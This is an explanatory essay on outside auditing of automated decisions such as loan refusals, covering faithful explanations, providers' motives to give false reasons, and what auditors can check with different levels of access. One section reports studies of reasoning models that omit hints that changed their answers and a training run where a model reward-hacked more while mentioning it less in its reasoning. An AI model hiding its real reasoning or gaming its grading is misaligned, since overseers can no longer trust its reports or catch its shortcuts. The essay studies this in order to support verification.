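# When AI decisions need outside verification: independent auditors for high-impact automated decisions

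## Automated decisions, their explanations, and auditors outside the system

Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies use software to decide who gets credit, insurance, a job interview or a benefit. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or organisation, or that a person makes based largely on software output. It is high-impact when it seriously affects someone's rights, health, safety, income or liberty. The provider, the party that runs the software, usually also issues the explanation to the person affected. Outside auditors check these decisions and explanations using their own methods.

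### One loan refusal, three questions

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $12,000 car loan. The bank's software scores her application below the cut-off, and two days later she gets a refusal letter. The bank gives one reason: "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", meaning that she has fallen behind on debts to someone else. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) includes this wording among 23 ready-made reasons on a sample form in its *Appendix C to Part 1002*.

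She could reasonably ask three things about this letter.

- Is the stated reason the real one? Late payments may have sunk her score, or something that the bank left out of the letter may have done it.
- Is the decision correct? Perhaps she never fell behind at all.
- Is the system as a whole acceptable? It might turn down Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances.

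Each requires different evidence. Someone has to examine the software to learn whether the reason is real, her and her debts to learn whether the decision is correct, and many decisions to learn whether the system is acceptable.

"Correct" needs a careful definition, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An outsider can check whether the facts were right and whether the lender's own lawful criteria, applied to those facts, lead to a refusal.

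A system can be unacceptable even if every reason it generates is true. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with Earnest, a student-loan company, Earnest scored refinancing applicants until September 2017 partly on the average loan-default rate at their college. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A letter citing the college's default rate would have been truthful, but in the Attorney General's view the practice would still have been unlawful. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million to settle. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) dates the agreement to July 10, 2025.

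### True reasons for wrong decisions, and the reverse

An explanation is a statement of which facts or factors led the system to its decision. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK data-protection regulator (the ICO), uses the word more broadly, for six kinds of information that include who is responsible for a system and how they tested it for fairness. The relevant kind for the loan letter is what the ICO calls a "rationale" explanation, which gives the reasons for a particular outcome.

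A faithful explanation names the factors that actually led to the decision. The CFPB's instructions to lenders set the same standard. A lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick the closest box, "insufficient credit references".

Now suppose the late payments belong to a stranger with a similar name, and a credit bureau has merged the two files. The software marks the applicant down for late payments, and the bank tells her so. This explanation accurately describes how the software reached its decision, but the decision is wrong. An engineer could study the software closely and find no fault in it, because the error was in the data. The sample form covers this case in a paragraph saying that applicants may dispute inaccurate entries with the credit-reporting agency.

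In a variation on this case, her file is accurate, and she owes so much relative to her income that any prudent lender would turn her down. The software rightly refuses her on that ground, but the letter falsely gives the reason as "length of employment". She may well stay in her job for another year, apply again and be refused again. False reasons also make discrimination harder to detect. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a lender free to give unfaithful reasons could state an innocuous one when race or sex was the actual ground.

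A lender can give applicants false reasons without meaning to deceive them. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, employees at the lender Earnest who manually declined an application had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked educational factors that the company's models used, such as school rank and degree type. When the real reason was missing, employees picked another. The allegation doesn't depend on whether the applicants should have received loans.

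Even "the factors that drove the decision" can be ambiguous. Say the software gives each application a refusal score from 0 to 1 and the bank refuses anything above 0.5. An applicant with both late payments and heavy debts scores 0.90. With the late payments alone she would score 0.86, and with the debts alone 0.85. The letter names only the late payments. Researchers have two common ways to grade it:

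- Sufficiency: keep only the named factor and see how far the score drops. It drops by 0.04, so late payments were nearly enough for the refusal by themselves, and the letter looks faithful.
- Comprehensiveness: take the named factor away and see how far the score drops. It drops by 0.05, so late payments hardly mattered, and the letter looks unfaithful.

Shanklin and colleagues show that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that requiring accuracy in general doesn't specify what an explanation claims, and that this has to be decided based on how the explanation is used. That seems right for refusal letters. If part of their purpose is to help people qualify next time, a letter that names only the late payments fails this applicant, who would clear them and then be refused because of her debts.

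### Three kinds of explanation

Most explanations of automated decisions take one of three forms.

Factor weights divide the score among the factors that produced it. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal letters. It starts from a reference applicant whom the bank would approve and swaps in the refused applicant's details one factor at a time. For example, a refused applicant might have 10 more points of risk than the reference. Swapping in her late payments first raises the risk by 7 points, and her debts then add 3. In the other order, the debts add 6 and the late payments 4. Averaging over both orders gives late payments 5.5 points and debts 4.5, so the letter lists late payments first. Real systems do this with many factors and every possible order. The shares depend on the reference applicant, so using a different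 one can change the top reason.

A counterfactual statement describes a change that would have altered the outcome, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $4,000 less." The EU's highest court has accepted that information of this type could be a clear enough explanation of a credit score. Auditors can also test the statement by lowering the debt by $4,000 and running the model again. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) classes a claim as directly verifiable when running the model on a concrete input settles whether it is true, so counterfactual statements qualify.

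A language model that screens applications can produce a written justification with its verdict, but the justification is further output from the same model and may not state what caused the verdict. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by adding one detail to a question. In its example, a model is told that a colleague, Jordan, stayed late, and answers that this was generous. When the word "secretly" is added, the model answers instead that Jordan was taking credit. Because that detail changed the answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy.

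Researchers disagree about how useful models' explanations of themselves are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies a looser standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and argues that these explanations do help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that they can persuade readers while hiding a model's faults, and notes that researchers can measure faithfulness only by proxies because nobody observes the decision process directly.

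### Verification, corroboration and the overlay auditor

Verification is checking a claim about the system, such as its explanation, by means the system does not control. In the loan case, this could be done by running the application again without the late payments. Corroboration is support for the decision itself from evidence outside the system, such as the creditor's payment ledger. A second explanation from the software would not count as either, because it comes from the system being checked.

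An Austrian dispute shows how much verification can require. A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. She asked the firm for the logic behind the assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that the firm said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and that the information it sent her showed very good credit standing, which could hardly be a faithful account of why she was refused.

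A Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the firm had to disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. It also included the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after the customer's own score, so that the customer could check the rest. The EU court did not adopt this list. It held that the firm must explain the procedure it actually applied, and that a bare formula would not be an intelligible explanation. The firm must also give anything it considers a trade secret to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer sees.

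An overlay auditor is a person, body or program that stands outside a decision system and checks its decisions or explanations by its own means. An expert who went on to test the firm's account against those records would be one. "Overlay auditor" is a descriptive label, and the nearest established term is external or third-party audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards set in advance. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* counts civil society groups, law firms, investigative journalists and academic researchers among the third-party auditors of algorithms. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight* defines "independent oversight" as an external group's review of how an organisation develops and uses AI. These terms tend to concern whether a system as a whole is acceptable,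 while an overlay auditor may also examine a decision to refuse one person.

Three other safeguards are easy to confuse with it.

Providers can test their own systems internally. Earnest's settlement, for example, requires it to test its lending models for discrimination every year and set up an internal oversight team. Such work can catch a great deal, and insiders see things that outsiders do not. But Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share the results, and that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent.

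Human oversight puts a person in the decision process, usually one of the provider's own staff. EU data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the data processing. How much a reviewer adds depends on what they can see. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that when an Earnest model failed to generate a specific reason for declining an application, an employee had to work out the reason with no insight into the model.

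One-off certification may well involve an outsider. For some high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires a "notified body", an independent organisation, to examine the documentation and development process before the system goes on the market. But the certificate covers the system as it was on one date, so even a sound certificate doesn't rule out a decision three years later based on a credit file that mixes two people's records.

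### From AI Guardians to outside queries

The proposal to put a separate layer of checkers over decision software dates from 2016, when the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published two short articles about it. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) imagine a bank sued for denying a disproportionate number of loans to African Americans. The bank replies that a program makes the decisions and that the bank had ruled out the use of race and stand-ins for race such as zip code. The plaintiffs point to Black applicants whom the bank refused despite credit scores as good as those of white applicants it approved. The court can find discrimination on that evidence, but it cannot tell whether the bank secretly had the program consider race or the program learned the pattern from data. Etzioni and Etzioni argue that a human expert could not tell by examining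 the program either.

Their remedy is to divide AI into operational programs, which make decisions, and oversight programs, which review them. They call the oversight programs "AI Guardians". Between this article and its companion, *Communications of the ACM*'s *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, they describe several types:

- Interrogators investigate why something happened. If a bank's program calls in a cancer patient's loan, an Interrogator would establish whether it used illegally obtained hospital records or inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements.
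- Auditors review a class of decisions, for instance whether financial-planning software steers customers towards products in which its developers have a stake.
- Monitors run alongside a system that keeps learning, such as a self-driving car that might copy speeding drivers.
- Inspectors review cybersecurity programs and follow up breaches.
- Enforcers act on violations. One might warn a military contractor about repeated hacks, then alert its clients or suspend its clearance.
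- Ethics bots infer a person's moral preferences from past behaviour and guide that person's devices accordingly.

The two articles make a stronger case for continuous oversight than they do for how it would work in practice. They reject certifying self-driving cars only once, before release, because a system that keeps learning can drift from what an inspector approved. They also note that a checker can be simpler than the thing it checks, as a circuit breaker is simpler than a house's wiring. But showing that a bank intended to discriminate would require the bank's instructions to its programmers as well as the program, and neither article describes how an Interrogator would get them.

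*Keeping AI Legal* says of who guards the Guardians, "We have no new answer to this question". The best hope it offers is an off-switch on every program, under human control. The companion article gives ultimate authority over oversight to the people who build and use the technology, and expects them to introduce some of the Guardians themselves. A Guardian that the bank commissions, configures and can switch off is a separate program, but the bank still controls it. The Center for Human-AI Innovation in Society still lists the regress of auditors needing auditors among the risks of having one AI audit another, and comments that humans must stay involved at some point.

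In *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*, a 2019 essay for *Wired*, Oren Etzioni and Michael Li propose that a neutral third party audit AI systems by querying them with hypothetical cases, real or synthetic, and observing the results. An auditor could test, for example, whether a decision changes if the defendant's gender changes, or if the loan applicants live in a historically minority neighbourhood. Etzioni and Li consider this a far better check on bias than explanations controlled by the algorithm's creator, and think companies should resist it less because it does not expose their code or data. They want regulators to insist on an interface for such queries wherever AI makes high-stakes decisions.

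Etzioni and Li still see a place for explanations, since a cancer patient will want an accurate and understandable account of a diagnosis. But an auditor can test an explanation by querying the system. If Netflix recommends *The Twilight Zone* "because" someone watched *Stranger Things*, an auditor can check whether everyone who watched *Stranger Things* gets the same recommendation.

With an interface like that at the bank, an auditor could resubmit the woman's application without the late payments, and then with an address across town. The results would help show whether the bank gave her the real reason and whether the software treats neighbourhoods alike. They would not reveal the merged credit file. Every result would be consistent with the bank's letter, because the software does mark people down for late payments. The auditor would need the other creditor's ledger to show that she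 never paid late.

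## Why a system's own explanation does not verify its decision

If the bank's letter were good evidence of why the bank refused the loan, an auditor would not need to query the bank's software. The bank might say the letter is good evidence because the bank knows its own system, has written down the reason, and may face legal penalties for writing a false one. The argument against relying on the letter has four premises.

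1. Providers can have reasons to mislead the people they make decisions about.
2. Someone who receives an explanation cannot tell a true one from an invented one.
3. Explanations can be unfaithful even when nobody means to deceive.
4. People tend to trust fluent reasons.

Conclusion: an explanation from the party being checked does not, on its own, show why the system decided as it did.

The conclusion follows if recipients can't recognise a false explanation and false explanations sometimes occur, whether through deceit or error. The premise about trust matters less. It suggests that recipients won't protect themselves by being sceptical. The argument concerns only whether the stated reason is the real one. A decision can still be wrong when its explanation is faithful, as the merged credit file showed.

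### Providers can have reasons to mislead

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes two kinds of motive for hiding the real reason for a decision. The first is legal, since a lender that uses sex or nationality where the law forbids it would incriminate itself by saying so. The second is strategic and doesn't require any wrongdoing. A provider may want to keep a useful factor from competitors, avoid bad press, or stop applicants from gaming the system. For example, if a bank found that people who apply late at night repay less often, it could reasonably worry that announcing this would lead them to apply during the day instead.

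*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes that explanations serve: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and helping people learn. A convincing false explanation would serve the first two about as well as a true one, but the other three need a true one. This suggests that a provider cares most about faithful explanations when its own engineers are looking for bugs, and least when it writes to a customer it has turned down. The provider may not have to lie, since it can often choose the least awkward of several true explanations.

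None of this shows that false reasons are common. Providers also have a motive to be honest, because giving false reasons can itself be an offence. The Massachusetts Attorney General's case against Earnest included such an allegation. But a penalty deters only to the extent that someone is likely to notice the offence, so deterrence depends largely on whether the recipient of a letter can tell that its reasons are false.

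### A single explanation cannot expose a false one

Le Merrer and Trédan compare the provider to a club bouncer who illegally turns people away because of their skin colour, but gives them another reason, such as their white shoes. They ask whether a person turned away can work out that the shoes had nothing to do with it.

Le Merrer and Trédan divide the facts about each person into legitimate features, which the provider is willing to cite, and forbidden ones, which it wants to hide. The system takes both and returns yes or no. They call a system legitimate if changing the forbidden features alone never changes its answer. In symbols, a legitimate system *C* satisfies *C*(*l*, *d*) = *C*(*l*, *d′*), where *l* is a person's legitimate features and *d* and *d′* are any two sets of forbidden ones. Someone outside the system can submit details and receive a decision with an explanation, but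 cannot look inside.

They also assume the provider follows fairly strict rules. It must always give an explanation that fits both the person's actual details and the decision. The bouncer can't tell a man in black shoes that his shoes are white, and he can't give someone a reason for being let in while turning them away. Real providers often face fewer constraints, which makes deception easier.

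A recipient can check that the explanation follows these rules. The woman with the car loan can confirm that she has the debts the bank mentions, and that debts can lead to a refusal. But she can't tell from one letter whether the bank refuses everyone with debts like hers. The explanation implies that it does, so it could be false in a way she can't detect.

She can't do better because every possible decision rule that uses only legitimate features can be paired with another such rule that gives everyone the opposite answer. Exactly one rule in each pair would refuse her, so half of all these rules would. The bank could be using any of the rules that would refuse her, and she can't rule them all out from one decision and one explanation.

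Most of these rules are absurd, and no bank could credibly cite one like "Refuse this applicant and nobody else". An applicant with a spotless file would have good grounds for suspicion if her bank gave a feeble reason. But most people who apply for credit have some weakness in their file, such as a short time in their job or a large card balance, and a bank that wanted a respectable reason would usually find one.

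A recipient who sees more than one decision is better able to check an explanation. If the man in white shoes sees someone else in white shoes walk in, he has grounds to doubt the bouncer. Le Merrer and Trédan define an "incoherent pair" as two inputs with identical legitimate features and different decisions. They prove that a system that always gives the same answer to the same input has such a pair if and only if it uses forbidden features. Evidence of a false explanation therefore always exists. Trying every possible input would find it, but real systems have far too many.

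### How hard incoherent pairs are to find

To see how long a search might take in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset, a standard research dataset that labels 1,000 bank customers as good or bad risks. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict the label from 24 features, and the networks averaged about 77% accuracy. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (a single feature in the data), age, and foreigner status.

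They then set aside 50 customers and gave each one, in turn, the forbidden features of each of the other 49, leaving everything else unchanged. This made 2,450 altered profiles for each network. When an altered profile received a different label from the original, the two formed an incoherent pair. Changing all four features flipped 4.25% of decisions on average, and changing only sex and marital status flipped 0.27%.

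These rates determine how many pairs a tester needs to check to find an incoherent one. If a share *q* of pairs is incoherent, the chance that *n* independently drawn pairs are all coherent is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair, this must be at most 0.01, so *n* must be at least ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.0425, that is 4.605 / 0.0434, or 107 pairs after rounding up. With *q* = 0.0027, it is 1,704 pairs.

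Le Merrer and Trédan give larger numbers for the same 99% confidence, 160 and 2,555. Their figures fit the formula with 0.001 in place of 0.01, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence. They also seem to have swapped the counts for employment and age, giving 490 and 368 where their rates imply 368 and 490. The table shows the recalculated numbers.

| Forbidden features changed | Decisions flipped | Pairs for 99% | Pairs for 99.9% |
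| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |

The correction makes the search about a third shorter, but a refused applicant still won't send a bank 107 test applications. If she tried, the bank could limit how many it accepts. She might also find nothing even if the bank discriminates, because altering her own details flips the decision only if her score is close enough to the cut-off. Across the networks, the standard deviation for all four features was 3.13 percentage points, nearly as large as the average, so it would take much longer to detect discrimination in some of them.

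These numbers are much less daunting for an organised auditor, because a computer can send 1,704 queries in minutes if the provider allows it. The figure for sex and marital status is low partly because those features rarely changed the networks' decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan show that heavier discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a lender approves 50% of men but only 40% of women with the same legitimate features, and every woman it approves would also be approved if she were a man. Then 10% of man–woman pairs are incoherent, and 44 pairs are enough for 99% confidence. The 40-to-50 ratio is exactly the threshold in the "80 percent rule", a US rule of thumb for when a difference between groups suggests discrimination.

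So the result is strong for recipients but fairly weak for everyone else. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude only that the deception is impractical for "an isolated user" to detect, and they suggest that users pool their observations.

### Unfaithful explanations without deceit

Many explanations, called post-hoc explanations, come from a second program that estimates which factors mattered to the first. The factor weights in the previous section are one example. Averaging over every possible order of factors takes too long when there are dozens of factors, so the program samples some orders at random. Martens and colleagues point out that running such a program twice on the same applicant and the same model can give two different sets of important factors. A bank could send either set in good faith.

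A 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues found that some post-hoc explanation methods can produce reassuring explanations even for models that have had no training, and so have learned nothing that an explanation could reveal. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) acknowledges this finding, though it defends such methods.

The same problem arises with language models that justify their own answers. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show how they reached the answer. Researchers test this much as in the earlier example about Jordan, by planting a hint that may change the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

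Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Young added six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion of the answer, to 498 multiple-choice questions ranging from general academic subjects to graduate-level science. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. When the hint was a user's suggestion, the rate across all models was 53.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. According to Young, an earlier evaluation by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

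A comparable failure in lending would be a model that rejects an applicant because of a stray comment in her file, then explains the rejection with two sensible paragraphs about her debts. Exam questions are very different from loan applications, so the rates may not carry over. In both settings, though, a model can be influenced by something and produce a plausible justification that omits it.

The applicant would probably be worse off than these rates suggest, because she would see only the final answer and not the reasoning behind it. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers shown to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which covers the same models and questions, reports that the reasoning and visible answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where the model had followed a misleading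 hint. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate in Young's test but diverged in 92.5% of cases, so the acknowledgements in its reasoning would not have helped an applicant who received only the answer.

Training can also make reasoning less candid by accident. Google gave an example in October 2026, when it published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and a longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the longer document. They come from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's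 solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from grading, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

Google did not intend to teach the model to conceal anything. A lender might do something similar by rewarding a screening model for justifications that draw few complaints, although Google's run doesn't show how large the effect would be there. Better models may not solve the problem, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

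The exact percentages may be unreliable. Young used three automatic methods to classify the same 10,276 answers as faithful or not, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing tests of faithfulness more generally, because a language model can give a different answer and explanation when asked the same question again. If a test compares single runs, random variation may look like the influence of a hint. Young reduced this risk by using fixed settings that minimise randomness, but probably didn't eliminate it.

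This criticism weakens claims about how often models are unfaithful, but it doesn't support a provider who wants people to rely on explanations. If researchers can't settle how often a model's stated reasons are the real ones after tens of thousands of runs, an applicant has little basis for assuming that the reasons in her single decision letter are real.

### Fluent reasons and trust

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, report that participants in a 205-person study who relied on an AI system's explanations trusted its wrong answers almost as much as its right ones. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and others in which "placebic" explanations, which gave no insight into the system's recommendation, led to about as much reported trust as real ones.

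Hatherley and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Kenny and others, who found that post-hoc explanations did not increase users' trust. And a person who has just been denied a loan has more reason to dispute the explanation than a volunteer answering quiz questions. The premise therefore seems more likely to hold for the bank's staff, some of whom may approve the software's output without checking it, than for the applicant. She may well be suspicious, but she can't tell from suspicion alone whether the letter is false.

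### Explanations that help doctors

Hatherley and colleagues offer the most direct defence of imperfect explanations. They argue that a post-hoc explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Their critics say that such explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding because they only approximate what the model did. Hatherley and colleagues reply that people rely on human experts' explanations even though experts often can't describe how they reached a judgement, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly speaking false.

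They support this with results from practice. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with help from an AI system. Some also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the system. Those radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the system's output. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

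Other studies found the opposite. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge one in which explanations made human-AI teams perform worse, and another in which explanations sometimes made people more likely to defer to the machine. So explanations help under some conditions, which researchers don't yet understand well.

The X-ray study suggests that an explanation can help when the person reading it can examine the evidence herself. The radiologist has the image, so when the map highlights a patch of lung, she can look there and judge whether there is a lesion. Her own examination provides the check, and she could still catch the error if the map were somewhat unfaithful.

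The loan applicant similarly knows her own payment history, so if the bank's letter mentions late payments, she can dispute the record and might discover the merged credit file. That is a good reason to require explanations even if nobody verifies them. But she benefits only if the letter names the true factor. If the bank writes "length of employment" instead, she has nothing to dispute and no equivalent of the X-ray to show her what the software responded to.

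The comparison with human experts also does not justify relying on an explanation alone. People rely on a doctor's account of a diagnosis without knowing how the doctor reached it, but they usually have other grounds for trust, such as the doctor's training, the possibility of a second opinion, and whether patients get better. Hatherley and colleagues similarly recommend combining an AI system's explanations with information about who designed the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. Their defence therefore supports explanations only as one source of evidence among several.

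### Explanations that predict behaviour

A second reply comes from evidence about language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* grades a model's explanations by how well they help predict its other answers. Mayne, Kang and their co-authors asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements on cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Five other models then guessed each model's answer to a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it.

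The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. A score of zero would mean that the explanations didn't help, and a negative score would mean that they misled the predictors.

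All 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%. The best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this to suggest that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. If so, an auditor who ignored these explanations would lose information.

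The same research also found that, depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that driving on would kill the women, it swerved into the men. This single further question showed that the model didn't follow its stated principle, even though the principle sounded reasonable.

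In most of the researchers' examples, sensitive features were not the main cause of misleading explanations. When models predicted people's income, their explanations were misleading more often if education or occupation changed, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use the most relevant facts, and are not hiding prejudice. This is somewhat reassuring about the models, but it does not rule out misleading explanations from providers, who can edit an explanation or choose a different one before sending it out.

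The average result gives a refused applicant some reason to think that a language model's explanation is informative. But if 7% of such explanations are badly misleading, roughly the rate for the larger models in the study, then 70 in every 1,000 applicants get a badly misleading one and cannot tell from the letter. The researchers could tell only because they gave the model a second case and observed what it did. That test was itself a form of verification, so the results are a poor reason to skip verification.

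### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by doing without a separate explanation. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. On this view, a provider making serious decisions should use a model that people can read.

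Suppose the bank replaces its software with a published scorecard. Each late payment in the past year adds 30 points, each percentage point of income that goes to debt payments adds 1, and the bank refuses anyone above 80. The bank tells the woman that she has two late payments and spends 35% of her income on debt payments, so she scores 95. She can check the sum herself and see that without the late payments she would score 35 and get the loan. Since she knows she never paid late, she can tell that the bank has the wrong data.

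The scorecard answers much of this argument. Its explanation is the model itself, so it can't misdescribe the model by mistake, and a forbidden factor would be visible on the page. Where a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one, the case for using it in high-impact decisions looks strong. Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models can be less accurate than opaque ones, but the loss of accuracy is likely to be smaller for a loan decision based on a few dozen facts than for an X-ray with a million pixels.

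But a readable model still helps only people who are allowed to read it, and the strategic reasons for secrecy apply to scorecards too. Le Merrer and Trédan demonstrated their result on decision trees, which are among the easiest models to read. The result held because their imagined customer never saw the tree. Publishing a scorecard also doesn't prove that the bank uses it. The woman's 95 points are consistent with the published rule, but a different program could have refused her for another reason. To rule that out, someone would have to compare the scorecard with what the bank's computers actually ran.

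## What an auditor can verify with different kinds of access

To compare a bank's published scorecard with what its computers ran, an auditor would need to get at those computers. Most outside auditors can't. What they can establish depends on their access, meaning what they may see or use. From least to most, the levels are:

- **Past decisions.** The auditor sees real applications, the decisions on them and the explanations, for example because refused applicants have pooled their letters.
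- **New queries.** The auditor also submits applications of their own and sees the results. Researchers call this black-box access.
- **The explanation procedure.** The auditor also gets the method that generates explanations, its settings, and the rule for choosing among several candidates.
- **The model itself.** The auditor can read the code and the model's internal numbers, or weights. This is white-box access.

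*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, logs and other records of how a company built its system. An auditor can have access to only these records or only the model.

Outside auditors can seldom do more than query a model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator and the typical white-box investigator as the model's owner. A company that deploys someone else's model falls in between, so a bank that bought its scoring software may be unable to show an auditor the model's internals. Access may also be shrinking, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making AI companies more restrictive about their data and models, although some still publish theirs.

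### Past decisions and explanations

Le Merrer and Trédan, who described the bouncer problem, suggested that users pool their observations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data such a group would need.

An explanation here consists of a region and a simple rule. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refuses people who earn $30,000 to $40,000 and have at least two late payments. The region is everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "refuse". In other explanations, the rule is a simple formula that approves some people in the region and refuses others.

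An auditor can then measure how accurate the explanations are:

- The *local loss* of one explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. If 200 past applicants fit the description and the bank approved 12 of them, the local loss is 6%.
- The *explainability loss* is the share of applicants whose explanation has a local loss at or above some threshold γ. With γ set at 10%, the explanation above passes. If 3% of applicants got explanations that fail, the explainability loss is 3%.

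Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg don't simply average the local losses, because an average can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

The size of the regions matters because a region containing only the applicant always has a local loss of zero, yet she learns from it only that the bank refused her. If the region contained everybody, the rule would be a replacement for the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define *locality*, λ, as the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers.

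The auditor sees a random sample of past cases and cannot choose them. To judge an explanation, they need other cases from its region, and these are rare if λ is small. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the following number of cases is enough:

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the relative error the auditor will accept in the threshold, and ε₂ is the error they will accept in the final answer. If every region covers at least 1% of applicants, γ is 10%, ε₁ is 20% and ε₂ is 5%, the formula gives 400 + 250,000 cases. A large lender has that many past decisions, but a group of refused applicants probably doesn't.

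They also prove a lower bound on the data needed. Every auditing method fails for some model and some explanations unless the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. In the worst case, then, halving the size of the regions roughly doubles the data any method needs.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example to show how small the regions can be. Each applicant is a point described by *d* numbers. The points lie on three spheres, one just inside the next, with a third of the points on each. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Each explanation is a ball around the applicant and a flat boundary separating approvals from refusals.

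For someone on the outer sphere, a large ball around her also includes curved pieces of the other spheres, and no flat boundary separates the pieces well. A small ball avoids this but contains hardly anyone. They prove that her explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. That limit is 1 person in 81 with 5 dimensions, 1 in 19,683 with 10, and 1 in 1,162,261,467 with 20. With 20 dimensions, an auditor would on average have to search more than a billion past cases to find one in the region.

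The billion indicates the scale of the problem but isn't a proven minimum. The constants in the lower bound are loose, and with both tolerances at 1%, the version in the proof shows only that about 84,000 cases would be too few. The spheres are also contrived, and real loan applicants are unlikely to be arranged that way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some region-and-rule explanations can be audited when the data is a table with few columns. They expect auditing to be hardest for images, where an explanation may hold for almost no picture except the one it explains.

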